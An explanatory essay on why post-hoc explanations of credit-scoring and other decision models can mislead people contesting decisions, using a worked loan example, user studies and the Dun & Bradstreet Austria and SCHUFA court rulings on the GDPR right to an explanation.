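# Designing AI explanations for adversarial parties rather than cooperative users

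## What changes when an explanation is read by an opponent

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The rule a model learns from past cases is often too complicated for even its developers to follow from input to result. Explainable AI research tries to make these results understandable. Developers use its methods to find faults in their models. Lawmakers and legal scholars also see explanations as a way for people to challenge automated decisions and for authorities to check the organisations that make them. An explanation that helps a developer find faults may be of little use to someone challenging a decision.

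Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She suspects that it has a wrong entry about her on file, and she asks why it refused her. A developer at the bank who notices an odd refusal may ask the same question about the same model. The developer wants the most revealing answer possible, because a hidden fault will cost the bank money later. The applicant gets whatever answer the bank chooses to give, and the bank knows that she may use it to argue that the refusal was mistaken or discriminatory. A frank answer could lose the bank this dispute and, if the same fault affected other customers, many more, while a bland answer would do it almost no harm.

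Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) named this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context, everyone involved wants the explanation to be as informative as possible. Their examples are debugging, scientific research, and a company developing a skin cancer detection system with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, as in the loan dispute. The creator is the bank, university or agency that built and uses the system. Bordt and colleagues treat builder and user as one party because their interests usually align. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. The explanation provider, typically the creator, answers requests for reasons from the decision subject or from an external examiner investigating on her behalf. An opposing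 party is anyone who reads the answer to test or overturn the decision.

A bank and a loan applicant may be only partly opposed, because a bank that turns away a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid and so has its own reason to correct mistakes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a similar assumption. They expect the parties to settle most disputes by negotiation, without a court, and they argue that a bank committed to its own lending principles should reverse its decision once the applicant shows that the refusal violates those principles. But they also observe that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over the evidence she would need. For the same bank, the conflict is probably mild over a clerical error in one file and sharp when the fault is unlawful or affects thousands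 of decisions.

### Two ways to explain one refusal

Most of the dispute concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has made its decision. They appeal to banks because they work with almost any model and do not require the bank to disclose its model. A toy example can show the two main types.

Suppose the bank's score starts at 40 points, gains one point for every €1,000 of yearly income, and loses one point for every €1,000 of debt and 15 points for every missed payment. The bank lends at 55 points or more. The applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 40 + 30 − 12 − 15 = 43, so the bank refuses.

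A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the result. The best-known methods are LIME, which examines how the model's output responds to changes close to the applicant's own values, and SHAP, which compares her with other people. The people or values used for the comparison are the reference data. With a single successful borrower as the reference, the attribution for this score looks like this:

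| Input | Applicant | Reference borrower | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −10 |
| Debt | €12,000 | €10,000 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −15 |
| Score | 43 | 70 | −27 |

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be reversed. An algorithm produces one by searching for the case most similar to the applicant's that gets the opposite result. Here the bank could tell her either that she would have received the loan if her income had been €12,000 higher, or that she would have received it if she had owed nothing. Either change would bring her to exactly 55 points, and which one counts as smaller depends on how the bank measures similarity.

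Suppose that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Without it, the applicant has 58 points and gets the loan. The attribution in the table would help her find the error, because the false entry has the largest share. The counterfactual about income is true, but she might respond to it by looking for a better-paid job. The bank could also hide the error with an attribution in which every figure is correct. If it picks as its reference a borrower with €40,000 of income, €10,000 of debt and one missed payment, who scores 55 and also got a loan, the share of the missed payment drops to zero and low income becomes the main reason.

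In this example, anyone who knows the formula can tell that the explanation was a choice. Real models take dozens or hundreds of inputs, and their formulas are rarely so simple. Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models generally have no single "true internal reason" against which to check an explanation. In their experiments, standard methods gave different accounts of the same decision, which supports this argument.

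### Reassurance, recourse and contestation

Whether the income counterfactual is a good explanation depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. If she accepts the refusal and wants a loan next year, she learns what income to aim for. Researchers call this recourse, which means accepting a decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one later. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and who can then look for another internship.

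Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or unlawful and seeking its reversal. Recourse and contestation start from opposite beliefs about the facts. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant seeking recourse accepts that the bank is right that she would not have repaid the loan, and tries to become someone who would. An applicant contesting the decision maintains that she would have repaid it. She therefore needs evidence against the decision, and Huang and Grote say this information must be a sufficient basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They also point out that she has to find the error herself. By their analysis, counterfactual explanations are an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation, so they would be a poor way for the applicant with the misfiled payment to find the mistake.

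A third purpose is reassurance, which providers have obvious reasons to like. An explanation reassures if the person who receives it comes to trust the decision or the process behind it. Research on procedural justice, which studies when people regard a procedure as fair, gives reason to expect this effect. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on that research to argue that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains itself intelligibly and shows respect. Two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that ordinary people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrows the gap.

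A study from University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin measured both how far explanations reassured people and how much people wanted to challenge a decision. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that an AI-assisted court decision had gone against them. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third read no explanation. ResponseSource's announcement of the results, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026), gives average answers on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached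 its recommendation. The feeling of being treated with respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanation and trust.

These shifts are sizeable on a seven-point scale, but the announcement gives no standard deviations, so readers cannot tell how large they are relative to the spread of people's answers. The participants also had nothing at stake, and the effects on real litigants are an open question. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how people were affected when their own cases went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

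A larger difficulty is interpreting the fall in appeals. Fewer appeals benefit everyone if the explanation shows people with hopeless cases that they would lose, but they let more mistakes stand if it soothes people whose rulings contain a mistake. The average intention to appeal falls in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to plant errors in some rulings and count how many participants found them.

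For the experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, and made it as unfair as they could. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting success for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time. Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All of the information was correct, but none of it helped participants see what the model was doing. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates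 gave their real exam results but left out what the model would have predicted for them.

The extra material made people more likely to agree with the model and trust it. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups, and their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for those who saw least. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule. The sample is small, and ratings of gender bias and of the model's overall ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Even so, the result suggests that a trusted explanation is not necessarily informative. The fullest explanation was the best of the three when measured by trust or satisfaction,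 but it contained nothing that a Black candidate could have used to challenge his prediction.

Bordt and colleagues suggest why trust is a poor guide here. We come to trust a human expert's explanations by testing them, over many dealings, against what happens and what other experts tell us, and an expert who wants to keep our trust has a reason to be truthful. A refused applicant usually gets only one explanation and cannot test it, and whoever gives it lacks that reason to be truthful.

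### What a litigant, a regulator and an auditor can compel

An opposing party can seek more information than the provider volunteers. In the European Union, the starting point is the main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to learn whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her and, if so, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to find out how much such a decision matters and what it could mean for her. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least allow her to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and "contest the decision". When Bordt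 and colleagues wrote in 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union had not yet settled how much explanation these provisions require.

A litigant is concerned with a single decision about her. She needs to know what the organisation had on file about her and how its result depended on those entries, in enough detail to point to a mistake. Before she sues, she has only her right of access and whatever the organisation chooses to add. In court, a judge can order the organisation to disclose more, within limits that vary by country, but she must first have a case that justifies the effort and expense. She also sees only her own result. If the bar-exam model had been in real use, each Black man would have seen his own prediction of failure, but not that every other Black man had received the same one.

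A regulator can see that pattern because it can look at many decisions together. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order an organisation to provide the information it needs, obtain access to the personal data and the equipment used to process it, and order changes if it finds a breach. These powers give it less need for explanations, because it can compare the decisions themselves and ask why similar people got different results. But the powers help only when regulators use them, and Bordt and colleagues count the generally low enforcement of the GDPR among the reasons why rights to an explanation may achieve little. Even a regulator that investigates may have no interest in the refusal that one applicant wants reversed.

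An auditor examines the system as a whole and asks whether it is defensible to use the model on everyone it affects, which Huang and Grote call justification. Answering that question requires the model's record over many cases and statistical expertise that no one can expect of a loan applicant. The burden of proof also moves to the organisation, which has to show that its model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the fault herself. To do the job properly, an auditor needs to run the model on chosen inputs and see the data behind it. A court or regulator that appoints an auditor can use its own powers to back requests for this access. Other auditors often have to negotiate with the organisation, which may decide what they can see and how many tests they can run. They may also have to take its word that the model they are testing is the one that made the decisions.

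## Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the explanation that did not match the decision

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much an organisation must tell a person about the logic of an automated decision. A mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

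CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and stated that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to this information, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month.

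In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had violated CK's right of access, because she could not understand from its answer how it had arrived at a prediction about her. The agency had two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it could not. It sent her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the final ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

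The Vienna Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) found that the city had no power to second-guess a final ruling. It also thought the agency's answer was very probably false. A less damning possibility is that the agency sent CK a different score from the one it sold to the operator. She could not tell which had happened.

### What the expert wanted CK to see

To enforce the 2019 ruling, the Vienna judge had to write an order so precise that nobody could doubt whether Dun & Bradstreet had obeyed it, and attach a daily penalty for disobedience. An order to supply "meaningful information" would be far too vague, so the judge appointed a university professor as an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert listed four items that CK needed to follow the calculation, and a fifth that would let her check whether the other four were true. Each of the five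 would help to expose a different kind of error.

| Item | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|
| The data about CK behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | An outdated entry, an entry about someone else, or a characteristic that the agency should not have used |
| The mathematical formula that turns the factors into her score | An input that the agency had not mentioned, an unreasonable weight, or a result that differs from her actual score |
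| The number that the agency gave CK for each factor | Correct data that the agency converted into the wrong number, for example by placing her address in the wrong district |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same number | An arbitrary boundary, or one that the agency misapplied, for example by putting her in the wrong age band |
| Other people's scores from the six months before and after hers | A formula that fits CK's score but is not the one the agency used |

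The expert required the formula to use at least all the data that the agency had already named, and to produce CK's actual score when she entered her own numbers. That score also had to make the conclusion about her understandable. These conditions would have exposed the mismatch at once, because a very good score cannot explain a refusal for poor credit.

For each factor, the agency also had to state the highest and lowest numbers anyone could receive, and the nearest points on either side of CK's own data at which her number would change. For example, if her age had counted against her, she would have learned at what age it would have counted less. To back up these extracts, the expert wanted the complete conversion tables and, where the agency had looked up a number by location, something like a map of the values.

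The fifth item is the most demanding, and it is necessary because many formulas can produce the same score for one person. The refused loan applicant from the earlier example scored 43, after losing 15 points for a missed payment. To hide that deduction, the bank could tell her that scores start at 25 points instead of 40 and depend only on income and debt, at the usual one point per €1,000. With her income of €30,000 and debt of €12,000, this invented formula gives 25 + 30 − 12 = 43, so nothing in her own file contradicts it. She can refute it only with someone else's file. For example, a borrower with €40,000 of income, €10,000 of debt and no missed payments scores 70 under the real formula but 55 under the invented one.

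Who chooses the comparison cases matters too. The invented formula is right for every customer with exactly one missed payment, so a bank allowed to pick the cases could choose a hundred such customers and pass. The expert's scheme made this difficult. Dun & Bradstreet had to list every personal score it had given out in those twelve months using the same calculation, and extend the period if there were fewer than 100. It had to document all of them in the same detail as CK's, or ask the court to select at least 25 to document. For each score it had to name the client and the date, so a suspicious judge could ask the client about it. It also had to account for every result that differed from the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems that had calculated the scores.

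### What the Court of Justice decided

Before ordering any of this, the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR supported it. It mainly asked whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can check that the decision was really based on it. The Vienna judge thought so, because otherwise any company could get away with a false answer and the right of access would be worthless.

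In paragraphs 55 to 58, the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let the person use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her point of view and contest the decision. Those rights cannot fully protect people who do not understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that the GDPR gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced, a right whose existence legal scholars had disputed since 2017. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

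This reasoning favours the decision subject, because it judges an explanation by how useful it is in a dispute, not by whether it reassures her. But it ties the amount of information required to a right that the GDPR hardly defines. Freiesleben and colleagues repeat Kaminski and Urban's observation that the regulation has "barely articulated" the right to contest. A judge who doesn't know what a successful challenge requires has little basis for deciding how much information is enough to mount one.

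The Court partly agreed with the agency about the form of the explanation. Under paragraph 59, an organisation does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and it cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The CJEU's press release adds that she must be able to understand how it used them.

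As an example, the Court suggests in paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and its value depends heavily on which changes the agency describes. The bank's applicant would have got her loan with €12,000 more income under both the real formula and the invented one, so a true statement about income would not expose the deception. Stating what would have happened without the missed payment would expose it. The Court did not say that an organisation must go through every entry it used, but a national judge who wants the explanation to support a challenge has good reason to require this.

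The Court then distinguished two possible failings behind the mismatch. If Dun & Bradstreet had never sent CK the profile it prepared for the operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her personal data, which includes data a company generates about her. If the real profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, paragraph 65 requires the company to explain the difference and describe how it reached the real profile.

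Paragraph 65 is useful to an opposing party because under it a contradiction triggers a duty to explain further. CK could invoke it only because the answer she received was clumsy enough to contradict the decision. If an agency sent a refused customer a poor score and a plausible but false account of how it arose, the customer would have no contradiction to point to.

### Who decides about trade secrets

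Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy, and Austrian law strongly supported it. A provision of the Austrian data protection act denied access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien noted that Austria's Supreme Court treats the algorithm behind a profile as a trade secret, and that companies routinely cited secrecy to justify giving almost no information or not responding to requests at all. As a result, the right to an explanation practically never applied.

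The CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance like this. Under paragraphs 74 to 76, an organisation that believes the information it is required to give someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand that information to the competent data protection authority or court. The organisation can still object to disclosure, but the authority or court weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

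The same procedure could make the expert's comparison list workable. The list contained personal data about at least 25 other people, and CK had no obvious right to read their credit files, but a judge could read them in her place.

She might then lose a case because of evidence she had never seen. The Vienna court raised this worry and questioned whether such a procedure was compatible with the right to a fair trial. It pointed to the EU directive on trade secrets. Under that directive, when a judge in a lawsuit over stolen or misused secrets restricts access to confidential documents, at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must still be able to see them. The CJEU said a court may order full or partial disclosure to the opposing party where an effective remedy requires it. But it did not adopt the directive's guarantee, and it did not list what she must receive when the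 judge sees more than she does.

The procedure also needs authorities with the time and skill to examine scoring formulas. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the procedure will add to their burden.

### Whether CK can know that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether the recipient must be able to establish that the information is accurate. The CJEU merged this question with two others into one, asking whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure actually applied. Its answer sets out what the agency must explain but contains no rule on how CK can test that explanation.

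The words "actually applied" rule out a fictional explanation, but that is little help to someone who cannot detect the fiction. The Court was specific only about the accuracy of the person's own data, which is the first item on the expert's list and which she can check under the general right of access. If an agency holds her correct address but assigns the wrong number to it, the copy of her data will look correct.

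Five months before the judgment, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), whose role is to give the CJEU independent advice before it rules, proposed a stricter test in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The information had to be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy. She also had to be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the agency's method and criteria and her result. The judgment cites the opinion on the right to an explanation and the procedure for secrets, but omits this test.

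The Court may have omitted the test without rejecting it. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves its application to national courts, and the Advocate General had also doubted that it could specify the information in as much detail as the Vienna judge wanted. The Court may have left verification to that judge. It may also have thought that the duty to explain what the agency actually did settled the matter.

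These readings lead to different results in practice. An agency could argue that because it never has to disclose the formula, its short explanation contains no secrets and it has nothing to hand to the judge. The procedure for secrets would then never start, and no one would test the formula. CK could reply that a court cannot enforce a duty to describe the procedure actually applied without some way to find out what that procedure was. Her argument seems better, since the agency's version would make the Court's central requirement unenforceable against anyone who lies convincingly. Still, the Vienna court had explicitly asked whether the judge should check the accuracy of the explanation as well as the claim of secrecy, and the CJEU's answer mentions only the balancing of interests.

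### Intelligible or verifiable

The case for a short explanation is serious. The GDPR requires information to be concise and in plain language, and most people can do nothing with a scoring formula. Advocate General Richard de la Tour argued that an explanation a layperson can follow is more meaningful than a complex formula, and would have required the agency to state its method, its criteria and their weighting. He also pointed out that such an explanation will rarely reveal a trade secret or another person's data. A long explanation can also serve an organisation that wants to disclose as little as possible, because readers can easily miss a damaging detail in it.

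But this argument depends on CK reading the explanation alone. The Vienna court assumed that she might bring in an expert, as people do in disputes over building defects or medical treatment. An expert can use a formula that means nothing to the client. Nor does brevity make an explanation adequate. The agency's answer, "equal weighting", was concise and easy to understand, yet it could not account for the refusal. A short explanation can fit many different calculations, which leaves the provider free to pick a convenient one.

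CK was fighting over €10 a month, and an expert's fee for checking the explanation would soon exceed the value of the contract. The agency would also face a heavy burden if thousands of people asked and it had to document 25 or 100 other cases for each request. The expert's scheme relied on the agency being able to write its calculation as a simple formula. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, an expert would probably have to run the model, so checking would have to start with the system access that the Vienna scheme kept as a last resort.

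Using separate documents for the two purposes would remove most of the conflict. CK could receive a short account that she understands, while an expert receives the formula and the comparison cases and reports to the judge on whether the account is true. Limiting this review to disputed explanations would keep costs down, and cryptographic methods could do part of the checking without revealing the formula. The judgment leaves room for this arrangement because paragraph 59 makes a formula insufficient on its own but does not prohibit one that accompanies a readable explanation. The Advocate General expressly accepted that combination where a company offers it voluntarily, but the judgment does not clearly state that a judge may order it.

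### Austria after the judgment

The CJEU answered more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court had given the agency two weeks to comply. Because the CJEU interprets EU law and sends the case back, the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose. As of early December 2026, the Vienna court does not appear to have published a ruling, so it is unclear whether CK received the formula or whether the expert's list still applies after paragraph 59.

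The Austrian data protection authority reacted much faster. In a letter to the credit industry's trade association on 11 March 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's own case. It told agencies that claim a trade secret to expect to hand the material over, and warned that violations could lead to fines. It did not say how anyone would check whether an explanation was true.

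Decisions against other agencies followed. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports one in which the agency had denied making any automated decisions. The court found that calculating a score is an automated decision when clients rely substantially on it, and that the agency had told the person too little. In September 2025 the authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 after a consumer lost an energy contract because of its score. In the decision, available from the privacy organisation noyb (2025), it found that the automated scoring was unlawful and that the agency had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic of the scoring.

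Two rulings by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court on 11 June 2026 narrowed the right. In the first, a man had asked a credit agency in April 2021 for the logic behind his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score two years earlier, and the lower court had thought it enough that the agency's clients treat such scores as a decisive factor. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set that judgment aside because the right to an explanation exists only where there was a concrete automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, and the lower court had not established one. The CJEU's earlier judgment in case C-634/21 allows a score itself to count as the decision, but only if the client draws strongly on it. CK met this condition easily because the operator had told her why it refused her. A shopper who finds that the option to pay by invoice has disappeared may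 not know that a score was involved, and only the shop and the agency can tell him.

The second ruling concerned the general statistics that an agency feeds into a score. A consumer argued that the statistics behind his score were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court disagreed, because such figures may be the same for many people and describe none of them individually. The court did not decide whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic of a decision. The Vienna expert had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to explain values of this kind, which do not come directly from the data stored about CK. Until a court settles the point, someone in CK's position can check that an agency has her correct age and address, but might not learn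 what it assumes about people of that age who live there. If the agency scored her mainly on socio-demographic data, that assumption could be the entire reason for the refusal.

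## The SCHUFA judgments and when a credit score must be explained

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If a credit agency never made such a decision, it can avoid the argument about what an explanation must contain. The agency only sends a score to a bank, which then decides whether to lend.

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit agency and holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks that turned down people with poor scores referred them to SCHUFA. SCHUFA replied that it supplied a non-binding probability and that the decision was the bank's.

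SCHUFA gave a refused loan applicant a score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weighting of the data as a trade secret. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in the resulting case, C-634/21, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. If only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would owe an explanation it could not give because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates.

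The law firm Loschelder (2023) noted that Article 22's general prohibition of automated decisions applies to scoring only where banks give the score a decisive role in lending. An agency that admits its score is decisive therefore has to show that it was allowed to calculate the score, as well as explain it, which gives it a strong reason to deny that the score is decisive.

The judgment did not settle how a refused customer could prove what role the score had played in the bank's decision. Some German courts ordered agencies to explain which data affected a score and with what weight, while others dismissed claims because the customer had not shown that the bank relied on the score. Three weeks before Germany's highest civil court ruled, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused most of the civil courts of carrying on with "business as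 usual" by finding new arguments for their old case law, and of failing in their duty to make EU law effective. The "principle of ineffectiveness" in her title plays on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make European rights unusable in practice.

### What SCHUFA told the claimants

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) decided four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the legal reasoning is almost word for word the same in all four.

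In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with the data it stored about them and a table of every score it had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the date, a rating level, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data, from "++" down to minus signs. The types were broad: past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year (such as applications for credit cards), the amount of credit in use, the length of the person's credit history, and general data such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. SCHUFA sometimes also used address data.

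That is far more than CK received in Austria, but the claimants still could not follow their scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter of 4 October 2023 in the first case. When the same bank enquired about the man several times, SCHUFA put the probability that he would meet his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%, without explaining why it varied. The variation could be innocent, because SCHUFA calculates different values for different purposes and his data may have changed between enquiries. But another customer's unpaid bill could have produced the same pattern if it had been in his file for a few months, and he could not have told from the table which explanation was right.

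The refused loan applicant from the earlier example would have had the same difficulty. A letter in this style might show her income as "+", her debt as "–" and her missed payments as "– –". She would learn that missed payments counted against her, but not that a single one lowered her score by as much as an extra €15,000 of yearly income would have raised it. Without that figure, she could not work out that removing the false entry would have raised her score from 43 to 58.

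*SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants wanted SCHUFA to explain how it had arrived at their scores and to pay the legal costs they had run up before going to court. In the first case, the regional court in Chemnitz dismissed the claim for an explanation. On 7 October 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden partly reversed that decision. It ordered SCHUFA to state the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's "Aussagekraft", meaning roughly how much a reader can learn from it about the person. SCHUFA appealed, even though it did not have to reveal the algorithm itself.

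### Why SCHUFA won

The BGH set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. Pfitzer sets out the three conditions the BGH took from C-634/21: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly serious way.

SCHUFA lost on the first two. The BGH held that calculating a score is a decision even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. It also held that SCHUFA's statistical procedure is profiling, which means the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as economic situation and reliability.

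It won on the third. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimant. According to the BGH, a score affects a person seriously enough only if someone else relies on it decisively when making, performing or ending a contract with them. The Dresden court must now check whether that happened with each score. It need not check whether the automated decision was lawful, because the right to an explanation does not depend on that.

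This condition may exclude the "base score", which is the score consumers know best. SCHUFA gave each claimant one, separate from the scores it sends to banks. In the first case it was 20.22% out of a possible 100%. SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only for the consumer's own information and never passes it on. If the Dresden court finds that this is true, nobody can have refused a contract because of the base score, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it under the GDPR, even to a consumer who finds her score alarming.

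The BGH also found the terms "most strongly" and "Aussagekraft" in Dresden's order too vague. The claimants have to rewrite those requests with a precision that the Vienna judge had needed an expert to reach. This is hard because they have to describe information that only SCHUFA has seen.

Better drafting may not be enough on "Aussagekraft", because the BGH held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. An individual may be able to use her GDPR right to information to show that SCHUFA misapplied its method to her, but not to find out whether the method predicts defaults well. Pfitzer notes that a new German rule, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, addresses this point. It regulates scoring specifically and has been in force since 20 November 2026. An entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) describes the government's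 first draft, from February 2024, as a response to C-634/21.

### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

Refused customers now have to prove something that happened inside a bank, but the BGH made that proof much easier. A claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Hubrig compares the rule to assuming that lightning and thunder belong together when one closely follows the other.

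The BGH based the presumption on the principle of effectiveness, which Janal had accused the lower courts of neglecting. It reasoned that none of the three parties involved in a score has all the information, so the right would have no practical effect if the person who knows least had to prove everything. It expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher courts, including those in Berlin, Munich and Stuttgart. It also rejected the argument that German banking law already obliges banks to check a customer's creditworthiness themselves. That duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

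Customers can use SCHUFA's own letters as evidence, because they list the scores it has sent out and the dates. The customer also needs proof of a refusal, which most people can get in writing. The lists in these cases went back only twelve months, so a person who waits too long may no longer be able to match a refusal to a score.

It is less clear how SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. Most obviously, it could offer a statement from the bank that the customer was refused for another reason, such as an insecure job. But the bank is SCHUFA's client and may want to avoid a finding that it lets an agency make its decisions. If a court accepted such a statement without looking at the bank's records, the customer would be in the same position as before October 2026.

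Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had applied the same threshold four months earlier, when it required a concrete decision about the man whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The German presumption would not have saved his claim as it stood, because it also requires a particular refusal or other unfavourable decision. It helps people who know that a decision went against them but cannot prove why.

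### What SCHUFA must explain once the right applies

If the Dresden court finds that a score was decisive, the 2023 letters were inadequate, because the BGH held that listing the types of data with a rating from plus to minus is not enough. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria it uses for each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It also has to address obvious puzzles in its answer, such as scores that differ widely for no apparent reason.

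This last duty resembles the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to explain a contradiction between an answer and a decision, but it is easier to trigger. The man in Dresden only had to point to numbers he could not reconcile, whereas CK needed an answer that flatly contradicted the refusal she had received. People who regularly ask for their data and keep the letters benefit most, because they have several scores to compare and are more likely to notice something odd.

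The BGH also followed the European judgment on the limits of the duty and on trade secrets. SCHUFA does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step. The BGH rejected SCHUFA's general objection that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA can still object to disclosing a particular detail, but it has to identify the detail and let a court or data protection authority decide.

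How detailed the explanation must be remains open. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the BGH left this question to the Dresden court, along with the claimants' legal costs. "We give past defaults much more weight than the length of your credit history" explains relative weight, and so does a table with the points for each, but only the table would let the loan applicant calculate how many points the false entry took off her score. Even a full table from SCHUFA would leave out the bank's threshold. She knows that 58 points would have been enough only because the example sets this bank's threshold at 55. In reality, SCHUFA may not know each bank's threshold, so she would also need an answer from the bank.

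### Transparency only after a refusal

SCHUFA announced that its appeals had succeeded, which is formally correct. Nicolas wrote in a headline that the court ruled in favour of the data collectors. Pfitzer and Rijo, who worked from the court's reasons, focus more on the easier burden of proof and the failure of the secrecy defence.

Hubrig accepts that the presumption is progress but sees a drawback in the judgments. People now have no right to find out how a machine calculates something about them until a loan has fallen through or a flat has gone to someone else. Hubrig argues that this turns a tool of self-determination into one for limiting damage, and removes a democratic check on systems that shape people's lives.

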